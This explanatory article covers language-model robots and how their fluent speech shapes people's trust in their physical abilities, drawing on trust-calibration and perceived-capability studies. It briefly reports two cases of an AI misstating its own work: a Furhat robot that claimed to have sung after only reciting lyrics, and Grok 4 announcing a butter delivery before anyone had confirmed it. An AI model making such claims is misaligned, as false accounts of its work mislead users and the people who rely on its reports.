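# Robots that speak fluently and act poorly: trust, expectations and honest self-presentation

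## Why do robots talk better than they act?

A language-model robot speaks through a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Researchers in human-robot interaction, the study of how people deal with robots, took up such machines quickly after 2021. *How Do We Research Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 86 studies that put a language model into a physical or simulated robot. These robots can converse on almost any subject, but their physical capability is far narrower, and a listener can tell little from the conversation about how narrow it is.

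Furhat, made by the Stockholm company Furhat Robotics, is a robot head with an animated face projected onto a mask and a motorised neck that lets it turn and nod (*FurChat*, 2023). If one stood on a kitchen counter, its language model could give the water temperature for sencha, explain why to warm the pot and ask about milk, but the robot could not make a cup of tea because it has no arms. Similar cases are on record. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) describes a shop robot that advised customers on wine. When a customer asked where to find the bottle it had recommended, the robot could name only the general category, which left the customer with two shelves to search. *Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025) reports that when an older Swedish participant asked a Furhat to sing, it recited the lyrics in a speaking voice and then said that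 it had sung.

### From microphone to motor

That singing Furhat had only the parts of a robot that handle speech. A microphone picks up the user's voice, and Google's cloud speech recognition turns it into text. The software also needs a rule for deciding when a speaker has finished. Irfan and colleagues had it wait for 1.2 seconds of silence instead of the default 0.8, because older people pause more, but the robot still interrupted the six people in their first study an average of about 14 times each.

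The text then goes to the language model, in this case OpenAI's GPT-3.5, as part of a longer document. The document begins with the persona, which gives the name, role and manner of the character the model speaks as. Furhat's three-sentence persona described a companion robot that tries to get to know its conversation partner and brings up personal details already mentioned, but it included nothing about what the robot's body could do. The rest of the document contained stored facts about the user, the dialogue so far, and finally the robot's name and a colon. The model continued the text from there, word by word.

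A developer can swap a robot's persona in seconds because it is ordinary text. *PACE* (2026) interviewed its participants, compiled the answers into a persona and loaded it into Ameca, a humanoid with an expressive face. The participants also met the same robot body with instructions to act as a generic polite assistant.

Speech synthesis reads the model's text aloud while the projected lips move in time with it. Furhat's smiles and raised eyebrows were random because the system didn't analyse the user's speech until the user had stopped talking. A talking head only has to speak and move its face. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, observed that a robot that only sits on a desk and chats "can work much like any other conversational agent".

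A robot that has to fetch something also needs a planner and a motor controller. The planner chooses the next action from a skill library, a list of what engineers have built or trained the robot's body to do. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) describes an early system of this kind, in which a language model received a list of the objects in an office kitchen and answered each request with a numbered sequence of skills. The list included tea as an object that the robot could pick up and put down on a table.

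*To Help or Not to Help* (2024) gave its language model separate tools for querying the scene, for physical action and for expression, which includes speech. The model outputs a command to speak and a command to pour a drink in the same way, as lines of text. To speak, the robot needs a working loudspeaker, but to pour the drink it has to find the bottle, grip it and tilt it over the cup at the right speed.

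The motor controller produces the robot's movements as joint angles, gripper positions and motor commands. Recent designs do much of this with a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) call the planning model the orchestrator and the vision-language-action model the executor, and name Figure and Google DeepMind as companies that divide the work this way.

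Builders can buy, replace or switch off a robot's language system without changing the rest of the robot. The coffee robot in *RoboCafé in the Open* (2026) has one computer for dialogue and another for the robot, connected by a wired network. *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026) describes a different coffee robot with an optional language-model component, which its operators did not use in the field deployment.

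Robots also get new language models more often than new bodies. Irfan and colleagues moved to a newer version of GPT-3.5 between their two studies but kept the same type of robot head. A table of ten studies in *Why did My Robot Just Change Personality?* (Ashok, Babel and colleagues, 2026) lists the social robot Pepper with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Pepper's developer kit still has a minimum requirement of Android 6.0, released in 2015, but *A Framework for Low-Latency, LLM-driven Multimodal Interaction on the Pepper Robot* (2026) presented another language-model framework for it. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide (2024) note that builders can run a small model locally or connect to a larger one over the internet. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, even reported on a head-only version of NEO, a household humanoid from the Norwegian-American company 1X,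 for controlling a smart home.

Changing the model name in a settings file can improve a robot's conversation overnight while its hands stay the same. This may widen the expectation gap, the difference between what a user expects of a robot and what it does.

### Why language came first

Language models learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, most of which people had already written for other purposes. There is no comparable collection of data on how a hand makes tea, including the joint angles, the grip and the moment when the lid sticks. Someone has to produce such data, often by steering a robot's arms remotely and recording the movements for a network to imitate. *Robot Demonstration Videos Should Include Transparency Disclosures* (2026) argues that film-makers should disclose when a robot is being steered remotely.

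Dialogue is easier to collect than demonstrations of physical tasks. For *J-CRe3* (2024), a Japanese dataset of conversations with an imagined household robot, crowdworkers received 100 yen, less than a US dollar, for each dialogue scenario they invented. Their instructions listed brewing tea and coffee among the robot's abilities, and they could write about these tasks without anyone performing them. A physical demonstration of the same task requires a robot, a kitchen, an operator and several minutes. Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, point out that robots with a human shape can learn from the large existing stock of recordings of people, which most other robots cannot use. However, ordinary video does not record how hard the fingers pressed.

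Talking also leaves much more room for error than grasping an object does. There are many good ways to explain tea, and listeners easily make sense of a clumsy explanation. When speech recognition failed in the Furhat study, the robot said something out of context, but the conversation continued after the participant corrected it or the topic changed. By contrast, many current manipulation algorithms often fail when the camera's viewpoint differs from the one in their training data, according to Liu and colleagues. According to an article on the news site Robohub, a machine may play chess well but still have trouble with an unfamiliar household object.

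Small failure rates also compound in a physical task, whereas a conversation can still be passable if one sentence in ten is poor. Suppose making tea takes ten physical steps, from finding the kettle to setting down the cup, and a robot completes each with probability 0.95. If the steps are independent and any failure spoils the task, the chance of success is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent. At 0.99 per step, it is about 90 per cent. Real robots can sometimes improve their chances by retrying a failed step, but this is not always possible when the step involves boiling water.

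Another reason is that a robot's physical mistakes can do damage. A developer can let a language model generate millions of bad sentences and throw them away, but a bad movement can break a cup, damage the robot or injure someone. At Andon Labs, the company behind *Butter-Bench*, a language model without a proper description of its robot's body steered the wheeled robot down a flight of stairs. It began to avoid stairs after the engineers told it about the wheels, but it often could not tell stairs from ramps, and it still drove off the edge of some stairs while moving closer to photograph them as a warning. According to Andon Labs' *LLM robots can't pass butter*, the same robot could solve mathematics questions that nobody at the company could.

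### Three kinds of body

Most of the robots that researchers have fitted with language models can do very little physical work. Furhat, Nao and Pepper are social robots, built to talk, look and gesture. Nao is a small walking humanoid, while Pepper rolls on wheels and carries a tablet on its chest. *Employing Socially Assistive Robots in Elderly Care (longer version)* (2023) sets out a programme for Pepper with older people that includes conversation, dancing, jokes, memory games, bingo and physical exercises. Almost none of these activities requires handling objects. The ten studies that Ashok and colleagues tabulated all used social robots, so what researchers know about how people respond to language-model robots comes largely from robots like these.

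Mobile robots with a language model added can at least move around, but not all of them can pick things up. The TurtleBot 4 in *Butter-Bench* is a wheeled base with a stereo camera and a laser scanner but no arm, so it could bring a cup of tea only if someone else had made it and loaded it onto the robot. Other mobile robots have arms and can fetch things themselves, though in a limited way.

Humanoids for housework are the newest robots on the market. NEO has tendon-driven hands with touch sensing and force control, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that this hardware still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, gave NEO's price as $20,000, or $499 a month. A Chinese competitor, the SeeLight S1 from GigaAI, is called a humanoid although it moves on wheels.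 Liu and colleagues would class it as a mobile manipulator, since they reserve "full humanoid" for machines with legs and dexterous hands. Robots in this group have the limbs to make tea, but buyers need to know how often they use them correctly without help.

### Measuring the gap

*Butter-Bench* tests how well language models plan for a robot. Andon Labs chose a robot without an arm so that poor manipulation could not affect the results, and had six language models from 2025 control it on a household errand, passing the butter. The models had to find delivered packages near the exit and infer from a refrigeration notice and a snowflake which bag held the butter. They had to notice when the person they were serving had moved from the place marked on the map, and ask where that person was. They also had to wait until the person confirmed taking the butter. One task required planning a long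 route in moves of at most four metres, and another combined these skills in a full delivery with a 15-minute limit. Each model had five attempts at each task. For comparison, three people operated the same robot through a web interface, with the same tools and no prior knowledge of the tasks or the building.

| Success rate | Human operators | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Llama 4 Maverick |
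|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find packages | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% | 20% | 0% |
| Identify butter | 100% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |
| Notice absence | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Wait for pick-up | 67% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Plan route | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Full delivery | 100% | 40% | 40% | 0% | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Mean | 95% | 37% | 40% | 27% | 30% | 23% | 7% |

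Each model attempted each task only five times, so 40 per cent against 20 is two successes against one, and the ranking of the models means little. Sharrock and colleagues attribute even the best route-planning score, Claude's 60 per cent, to luck, because failed attempts let the robot drift round a corner. The gap between the models and the people is more meaningful. No model noticed in any attempt that the person was missing. Grok 4 sent the message "Butter delivered at your location!" and headed for its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have answered. Special training did not help either, since Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had tuned for reasoning about physical settings, scored below the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro.

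These figures are from the autumn of 2025, and the leading developers have since released stronger models, which may well do better. The benchmark also does not test grasping, and at the time Sharrock and colleagues thought the executor limited robots more than the orchestrator did at jobs such as unloading a dishwasher.

The gap between speech and action has narrowed most on short errands from a known list. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) reports a trial in which a robot received nine spoken instructions ten times each. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot picked the right action, called the right tool and physically carried out the action. With a language model, it succeeded in 84 of 90 attempts, compared with 44 for a system that matched keywords. When told "I'm thirsty", the language model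 chose to fetch something, while the keyword system failed every time. The language model's few errors came from matching ambiguous wording to an action outside the system's rules. Physical execution was no longer the weak point on these errands, but the trial covered only nine instructions.

Household demonstrations have also improved. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) describes a SeeLight S1 robot that took a spoken request for breakfast, warmed some fried chicken in a microwave and served it with bread, all in less than eight minutes. The demonstration took place in a model apartment, while a first batch of 100 robots had gone into household testing.

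How well such machines perform in an unprepared home is harder to establish. Volunteers for RoboArena, a public leaderboard for general robot-control models, test the models in pairs. Their results show which of the two is better, but not how often either would succeed in a given kitchen. Some teams of volunteers left many of their assigned tests unfinished, according to *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, and the leaderboard now flags models with few trials. Chris Matthieu of RealSense, which makes cameras for robots, said in Dunya News' *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can't multitask* (2026) that most of the humanoids people see are under remote control or follow very specific paths and chores. NEO was on sale in October 2026 but worked under an operator in a virtual-reality headset, according to *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в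 квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) in the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра. Its success at a chore such as making tea may well depend on the operator's skill.

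## What does it mean to trust such a robot to the right degree?

The owner of a household robot has to decide whether to let it try each chore. If the robot talks well, a pleasant conversation may be the owner's only evidence that it can carry a full cup. Engineers studied this kind of decision long before robots could converse, mostly with autopilots, ships and factory controllers, and robot researchers still use those engineers' vocabulary.

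### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the robot carry the cup. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, defined trust as a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. They linked trust to reliance through a chain of steps taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Someone may trust a robot with the cup and still carry it themselves because that is quicker, or hand it over with very little trust because they have a broken wrist and nobody else is at home.

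Trustworthiness is a property of the robot. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (Mazzola, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes it as whatever makes trust in an agent well placed, including the agent's abilities, reliability, safety, appearance and social behaviour. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a robot's body, behaviour and signals help users and bystanders rely on it appropriately in a given context. By this second definition, a robot that drops cups could become more trustworthy without dropping fewer of them, if it gave people a more accurate idea of how often it drops them.

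Reliance can go wrong in two ways, which engineers call misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on a machine when its performance does not justify doing so. One of Lee and See's examples is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse means rejecting a machine that would have helped, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

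### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See used three terms for how well a person's trust fits a machine. One of them, calibration, is the match between trust and the machine's capability. If a robot delivers six cups in ten without spilling, a user who expects about six is well calibrated. A user who expects nine overtrusts the robot, and one who expects three distrusts it.

Resolution is how finely users adjust their trust to a robot's level of capability. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60 or 90 per cent of the time. If this user expected every robot to succeed 75 per cent of the time, they could be right on average and still be unable to tell a good robot from a poor one.

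Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust has low functional specificity might see a robot grasp cups reliably and assume that it will also hand them over safely, which is a different skill. Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes from one situation to the next. If a robot finds cups easily in daylight but misses them in a dim kitchen, its user should trust it less in the evening. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of explainable AI, argues that high-stakes systems need users who recognise such situations and adapt to them, not just a higher or lower average level of trust.

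### From conversation to grasping

Specificity hardly matters for a machine that does one thing, but a language-model robot combines a very strong function with a weak one. Suppose a robot answers 95 per cent of questions well and grasps half of the objects it reaches for. A user who expects it to succeed at anything about 72 per cent of the time is almost perfectly calibrated on average but wrong about both functions. That user would ask it too few questions and rely on it too often to grasp objects.

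Lee and See distinguished information about a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its makers built it). A talking robot can convey process and purpose by explaining how it would carry a cup and saying that it is there to help, but the user learns nothing about its grip from this. In an experiment that Lee and See cite, operators who had read a description of an automated system's purpose started out with high trust based on that purpose, before they had much experience of the system's performance.

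People judge a robot's skills separately to some extent. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018), 32 people watched a Fetch, a mobile robot with one arm, succeed or fail at two household tasks. The tasks involved either picking up and placing objects or moving around a room. The participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they trusted the robot with other tasks. Their ratings for the task they had watched differed by 0.28 points on average from their ratings for other tasks of the same kind, and by 1.78 points from their ratings for tasks of the other kind. Their trust in the other kind of task also changed after the demonstration, but by less. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) likewise found that trust developed differently when a robot delivered materials and when it gathered information.

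Soh and colleagues went on to model trust as a function of the task, with a value between 0 and 1 for each task *x*. When the robot succeeds or fails at one task, the model revises its values for other tasks according to their similarity. One version calculates this as

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)<sup>T</sup> M (x − x′))

where x and x′ are lists of numbers derived from English descriptions of two tasks and the matrix M determines which differences between them count. The result is 1 for identical tasks and falls towards 0 as they become less alike. Models of this type predicted people's trust in unfamiliar tasks better than models that gave each robot a single trust value. A user with low functional specificity is someone for whom even very different tasks score as similar, so that one good conversation raises trust in everything.

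Participants who had seen the Fetch succeed at a hard task were willing to trust it with easier ones, but success at an easy task raised their trust in it on harder ones much less. The same reasoning could badly mislead people about a robot that talks, because explaining the chemistry of tea is harder for a person than carrying a cup of it, but usually easier for a robot. The Fetch did not converse with anyone, though, so the study doesn't show how much trust people carry over from talking to grasping.

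Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, tested how a robot's social behaviour affected trust in an unrelated skill. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog to search a yard for cubes with code symbols on them, while a hidden researcher steered the dog. For some students the dog found useful cubes, and for others it mostly failed. It also either followed its partner around and hopped when they found something, or kept its distance. The dog then pointed to answers on nine abstract-reasoning puzzles, and five of those answers were wrong. Students whose dog had been attentive but bad at searching followed its wrong answers about as often as those whose dog had searched well. Students whose dog had been inattentive and bad at searching followed them less often, though this difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.05). The same pattern was much clearer in the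 trust questionnaire. The dog never spoke and the puzzles required no grasping, but its attentiveness still affected how far people trusted its reasoning.

A talking robot produced a similar effect in a small pilot study. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, asked people to solve a mystery with Misty II, a mobile social robot. One version offered encouragement and help without being asked, while the other mostly answered questions. People gave the encouraging robot an average trust score of 67 out of 100, compared with 39 for the other, and rated it higher on the reliability items, at 65 against 40. Their answers were not reliably more accurate than those of people who worked with the other robot. Some of the extra trust may have been deserved, since the encouraging robot gave helpful guidance in 84 per cent of exchanges and the other in 68 per cent. The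 comparison also included only 24 sessions. When Heron and Lau added five in which speech recognition had largely failed, the estimated advantage fell from about 15 points to 7, with a margin of error that included zero.

### What a questionnaire leaves out

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a robot and what the robot can do. A trust questionnaire measures only the trust, so nobody can tell from a score of 67 alone whether it is too high or too low.

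A general trust score also hides differences between tasks. Soh and colleagues gave participants a standard questionnaire about their overall trust in the robot. Scores correlated at 0.93 to 0.94 with trust in tasks of the same kind and difficulty as those participants had just watched, but only at 0.5 to 0.6 with trust in a different kind of task. Squaring these figures shows that overall trust accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the variation in trust for the similar tasks, but only a quarter to a third for the different kind. If the same holds for conversation, asking people after a chat whether they trust a robot is a poor way to find out whether they would trust it with a physical task such as carrying a cup of tea.

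Researchers use different questions to measure trust in robots. *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (De Souza, Sousa and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 articles and found that ten did not define trust. Nine of the 34 used questions the researchers had written themselves, such as how trustworthy the robot appeared, and seven used only a validated scale.

What people say about trust may also differ from what they do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes an experiment by Schmitt and colleagues in which people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot. Their stated trust differed so much from their use of its help that the researchers coined the term "trust reliance paradox". The same article also cites a study that found a strong relationship between stated trust and reliance. Few researchers check whether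 the two match. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on uncanny agents and trust, counted 46 studies that used only self-reports and seven that also observed decisions or actions. In five of those seven, the participants judged hypothetical scenarios or static depictions and never interacted with an agent.

The evidence is weaker still when it comes from a single short meeting. Pagliarani and colleagues point out that appearance dominates first impressions and that novelty effects fade over weeks. The robot also changes over time. A software update may improve its grasp while the owner still expects what they saw on the first day, or its gripper may wear out while months without an accident make the owner more confident. Pagliarani and colleagues consider the most important case to be the person who has come to overtrust a robot after many routine handovers, and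 a study with one session per person can't detect this.

Behaviour is not a perfect measure either. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes that people can decide to rely on a machine whether or not they think highly of it, as with the person with the broken wrist. According to *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, there may be no behaviour to observe if a person never interacts with the system. Studies therefore need both kinds of evidence, along with tests of the robot itself.

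### Measuring errors in both directions

Pagliarani and colleagues propose a measure that combines all three. Researchers ask users to estimate a limit that matters for the interaction, such as the robot's success rate at a task, how far it can sense or how much contact it can tolerate. They test the robot to find the real value, then take the signed difference:

signed difference = user's estimate − tested value

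The result is positive if the user overestimates the robot and negative if the user underestimates it. If a user thinks that a robot can hear commands from eight metres away and tests show that the limit is five, the difference is +3 metres. Researchers should report overestimates and underestimates separately, because they have different consequences and remedies. They should also state who the users were, how much experience they had with the robot and how they gave their estimates.

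During the same sessions, researchers record how often people intervene, override the robot, avoid it unnecessarily or pull back to protect themselves. Pagliarani and colleagues give the example of a soft-armed humanoid that hands a cup of water to an elderly hospital patient. Researchers would compare the contact force the patient expects with the measured force, and note whether the patient draws back.

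For a language-model robot, the main advantage of this measure is that users estimate each ability separately. A user might be exactly right about how often the robot understands a question but wrong by 40 percentage points about how often it picks up a cup. An overall trust score would hide that difference. The measure is still only a proposal, and it depends on a good test of the robot. If the robot's success rate comes from a tidy laboratory, a user who accurately estimates a lower rate in their own cluttered kitchen could appear to distrust it.

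### A hot cup

An example with invented numbers shows what such errors cost. Suppose that a robot can carry a hot cup across a kitchen without spilling with probability 0.6, but its owner, after some good conversations, puts the probability at 0.9. A delivered cup is worth 1 to the owner, a spill costs 4, and doing without the robot counts as 0. If the probability of success is p, the average result of relying on the robot is

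p × 1 − (1 − p) × 4 = 5p − 4

which is positive only if p is above 0.8. The owner expects an average gain of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = 0.5 per cup and lets the robot carry it. The real average is 5 × 0.6 − 4 = −1.0, a loss. The signed difference is +0.3.

The same mistaken belief would do no harm if the robot were carrying a biscuit. If dropping the biscuit counts as a loss of only 0.5, relying on the robot is worthwhile whenever p is above one-third, and at 0.6 the average gain is 0.4. An overestimate leads to a bad decision only when the break-even point lies between the owner's estimate of p and its true value.

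Suppose that a neighbour owns a better robot, which delivers a hot cup with probability 0.95. It speaks haltingly, and the neighbour puts the probability at only 0.7. The neighbour therefore expects an average loss of 0.5 per cup and never uses the robot for this, although using it would bring an average gain of 0.75. The neighbour's signed difference is −0.25. The average signed difference for the two owners is only +0.025, which looks like excellent calibration even though both made the wrong choice.

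Few people calculate expected values when deciding whether to trust a robot at home. Lee and See thought that such calculations were useful for working out how much trust a machine deserves, but that people's actual trust depends heavily on feeling and on what kind of thing they take the machine to be. The way a robot speaks could plausibly affect both.

The two mistakes also differ in how easily experience corrects them. The owner of the clumsy robot has a 78 per cent chance of seeing at least one spill in the first three cups, though a spill may burn someone. Pagliarani and colleagues regard overestimation as the more dangerous error because it can end in physical contact that the user did not expect. The neighbour never sees the better robot carry a hot cup, so the estimate could stay at 0.7 unless someone arranges a demonstration.

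## Does fluent speech make a robot seem physically abler?

The owner who trusted a clumsy robot with hot cups had formed a high opinion of it by talking with it. In *Perceived Robot Capability*, Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015) tested whether people infer physical skill from speech. Viewers thought a robot was somewhat better at household chores if it spoke, even though speaking didn't help it do the chore they watched. Whether they saw the robot succeed or fail affected their opinion more than three times as much as whether it spoke.

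That experiment predates large language models, so the robot spoke scripted lines. Researchers have since put language models into robots and asked people about those robots, but they have mostly measured things other than how physically able the robots seem.

### True and perceived capability

Cha and colleagues distinguished what a robot can do from its perceived capability, which is what users believe it can do. They divided each into a physical part, such as doing laundry, and a social part, such as understanding what someone says. Both parts consist of particular skills, for example folding clothes or telling jokes.

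An improvement to a robot changes people's opinion of it only if they notice the new skill and think it matters for what the robot can do overall. They may not notice if engineers have only added a sensor for recording audio. If either condition fails, people underestimate the improvement, which Cha and colleagues call under-perception. In over-perception, a real skill leads people to believe the robot has other skills that it lacks, as when they chat with it about sport and conclude that it can do the laundry.

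Cha and colleagues measured perceived physical capability with a list of fourteen household jobs, including wiping surfaces, taking out the rubbish, bringing a drink, pet care and child care. For each job, people rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a statement beginning "I believe the robot is capable of". A similar list covered social abilities, such as understanding the user's emotions and following the direction of a conversation.

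Their first study used these lists to examine speed. It recruited 20 people and analysed data from 14, who watched a robot fetch a microwave meal in 2.3 minutes and again in half that time. The viewers noticed that one robot was faster, but their average ratings of physical capability, 3.66 and 4.00, did not differ significantly. Cha and colleagues interpreted this as under-perception. But a study of 14 people could easily have missed a real effect, and the difference of 0.34 is nearly as large as the one they later found for speech.

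### A dropped microwave meal

The speech study was much larger. Viewers watched videos of a robot entering a kitchen where an actor was washing dishes, opening the microwave, taking out a meal, closing the door and leaving. In half of the videos, the robot dropped the meal and left without acknowledging the mistake. Cha and colleagues used videos partly because the robot could not do the task reliably enough for live sessions.

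They also varied two kinds of speech. Functional speech warned the actor about the robot's movements, for example "Be careful, I'm going to move backwards." Conversational speech was small talk about basketball, unrelated to the task. The robot gave warnings, chatted, did both or stayed silent, and it either succeeded or failed, which made eight videos. Each person watched one of the 28 possible pairs of videos. Cha and colleagues recruited 225 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They excluded those who failed questions about the videos or had taken part in an earlier study with the robot. This left 186 people, with six to eight for each pair.

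Viewers rated the physical capability of speaking robots at 4.74 out of 7 on average and that of silent robots at 4.35, a difference of 0.39. Success mattered more. Robots that fetched the meal averaged 5.30 and those that dropped it averaged 4.04, a difference of 1.27. When viewers had to choose the physically abler of their two robots, they picked speaking robots 60 per cent of the time and successful robots 69 per cent. Speech had its largest effect on perceived social capability, which rose from 2.02 to 4.92. Dropping the meal did not significantly lower that rating.

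The two kinds of speech produced a more complicated pattern:

| Perceived physical capability (1–7) | Robot fetched the meal | Robot dropped the meal |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational speech | 5.59 | 3.93 |
| Functional speech | 5.18 | 4.14 |

Viewers rated the robot as more physically capable when it chatted than when it gave warnings if it succeeded at its task, but slightly less capable if it failed. Cha and colleagues suggested that small talk raises expectations, so viewers are disappointed when the robot drops a meal. Some viewers also commented that the warnings "revealed its limitations", which could explain why the successful robot got lower ratings with warnings than with small talk. But the analysis found no significant interaction between type of speech and success, so the reversal may well be due to chance. The experiment provides stronger evidence that speech raises perceived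 physical capability than it does about which kind of speech has that effect, or when.

The paper's statistics also contain errors. Its main tests imply more ratings than 186 people could have given by watching two videos each. It reports a p-value below 0.001 for functional speech, but the accompanying test statistic corresponds to about 0.008. These errors do not change the averages, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact significance levels.

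An earlier pilot gave a similar result. In *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* (Cha, Dragan and colleagues, 2014), 48 people watched videos of HERB, a two-armed mobile robot, which either chatted or stayed silent and either fetched the meal or dropped it. The speaking robot scored 5.20 for physical capability and the silent one 4.62 (p = 0.035). The pilot may not be independent support for the later study, because both papers report exactly the same age range, average age and average familiarity with robots for their participants, even though the pilot had 48 and the later study had 225. The most likely explanations are a copying error or overlapping samples, and if the samples overlapped, the two papers amount to a single result.

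### Chores that involve talking

Part of the effect may be reasonable. Three of the fourteen jobs on the physical list were child care, acting as an alarm system and helping someone get ready, and a robot that can speak is better suited to all three. If speech raised each of those ratings by 1.8 points and left the other eleven, including laundry, tidying and cooking, unchanged, the average would rise by the observed 0.39. Cha and colleagues reported only the average, so their results do not show whether anyone thought the robot could grip things better.

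Viewers also rated the silent robot above the midpoint of the scale for a list of tasks that included laundry and lawn work, though they had only seen it fetch or drop a single meal. Speech therefore added to a high opinion that viewers had already formed from the robot's appearance and one short performance. The ratings don't measure how far viewers overestimated the robot, because they are not estimates of a success rate.

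The results also come from a robot with two working arms. Fluent speech is unlikely to convince viewers that a Furhat head can handle objects, because they can see it has no hands. Speech can mislead viewers most when the body looks capable of the task, as with a humanoid that has hands but seldom grasps a cup properly.

### Good grammar and wrong answers

In *What Am I?*, Ali, Green and Iqbal (2024) varied how well a robot spoke, not whether it spoke. Sixty people who spoke only English played three rounds of a guessing game with a Nao. The robot described an animal, and the person guessed it from a list. The competent robot confirmed the right answer, while the incompetent one rejected it and named the wrong animal. The fluent versions used correct English, and the others made mistakes common among learners, such as asking "What I am?" Each person met one of the four versions and rated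 it from 1 to 5.

| Average rating (1–5) | Verbal competence | Intelligence | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent and competent | 4.53 | 4.07 | 3.87 |
| Fluent but incompetent | 4.60 | 3.27 | 3.20 |
| Disfluent but competent | 2.67 | 3.40 | 3.73 |
| Disfluent and incompetent | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.73 |

People rated the disfluent, incompetent robot significantly lower for intelligence and reliability than each of the other three. Good grammar apparently helped the incompetent robot most, raising its reliability score by 1.47 points, compared with only 0.14 points for the competent robot. Ali and colleagues compared the four groups in pairs and did not directly test the difference between these two gains. Based on their published figures and assuming 15 people in each group, that difference is about 1.7 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

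Fluency had less effect on whether the robot met people's expectations. On this measure, the average rating was 4.00 for the fluent, competent robot, 3.47 for the disfluent, competent one, and 1.73 for the disfluent robot that gave wrong answers. The fluent robot that gave wrong answers did not score significantly higher than the disfluent one that did. Its players seem to have noticed that it fell short of their expectations but still thought it fairly intelligent.

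This experiment is weak evidence about perceived physical ability, because the task was verbal and the incompetent robot failed by saying the wrong thing. Ali and colleagues also defined fluency narrowly. They changed only the grammar and left out hesitation, which people might have mistaken for a malfunction. A language model's fluency includes much more, such as following a change of subject and answering unplanned questions. The robot's mistakes were also those of someone learning English, and listeners may have applied their prejudices about such speakers to it. If so, bad grammar could have lowered the robot's scores more than good grammar raised them.

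### Robots with a language model

Kim, Lee and Mutlu (2024), in *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction*, studied a robot with the wider kind of fluency. Thirty-two people used GPT-3.5 as a text chat, as a voice from a Pepper robot hidden behind a screen, and as a visible Pepper robot that spoke and gestured. Each person did one of four kinds of task with all three. In one, the language model gave instructions for making a café drink and the person did the physical work.

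The questionnaires showed no significant difference in perceived intelligence between the text, voice and robot versions. In interviews, though, five people who had made drinks imagined that a future robot would use its arms to demonstrate the steps. Another complained that Pepper's movements seemed random beside such high-quality speech, and found the combination slightly creepy. Kim and colleagues concluded that the sophisticated language had led people to expect equally sophisticated non-verbal behaviour, and noted that users of the text and voice versions had not looked for it.

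That comparison cannot isolate the effect of the language, because text and a hidden voice have no visible body, so nobody would expect them to gesture. Kim and colleagues acknowledged that they needed a robot without a language model for comparison. The expectations they recorded also concerned gestures and demonstrations, which are closer to conversation than lifting or gripping is.

In *You Might Like It* (Pineda, Mahmood and colleagues, 2023), 20 people built structures from plastic pipes while an industrial robot arm fetched parts for them. Between requests, the arm asked about travel, films and sport. It had no language model, and a hidden experimenter chose or typed its remarks. Eighteen people answered its first question. One of them described the video game Tetris to the arm with hand gestures, although it had no face and no camera. Another said they had expected a machine that simply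 followed commands, then realised there was more to it and "overshot" in the other direction.

Pineda and colleagues warned that language models could confuse people about a robot's physical capabilities unless developers adapted the models to the robot. Their evidence was essentially one interview. Everyone in the study heard the small talk, so there was no comparison group without it.

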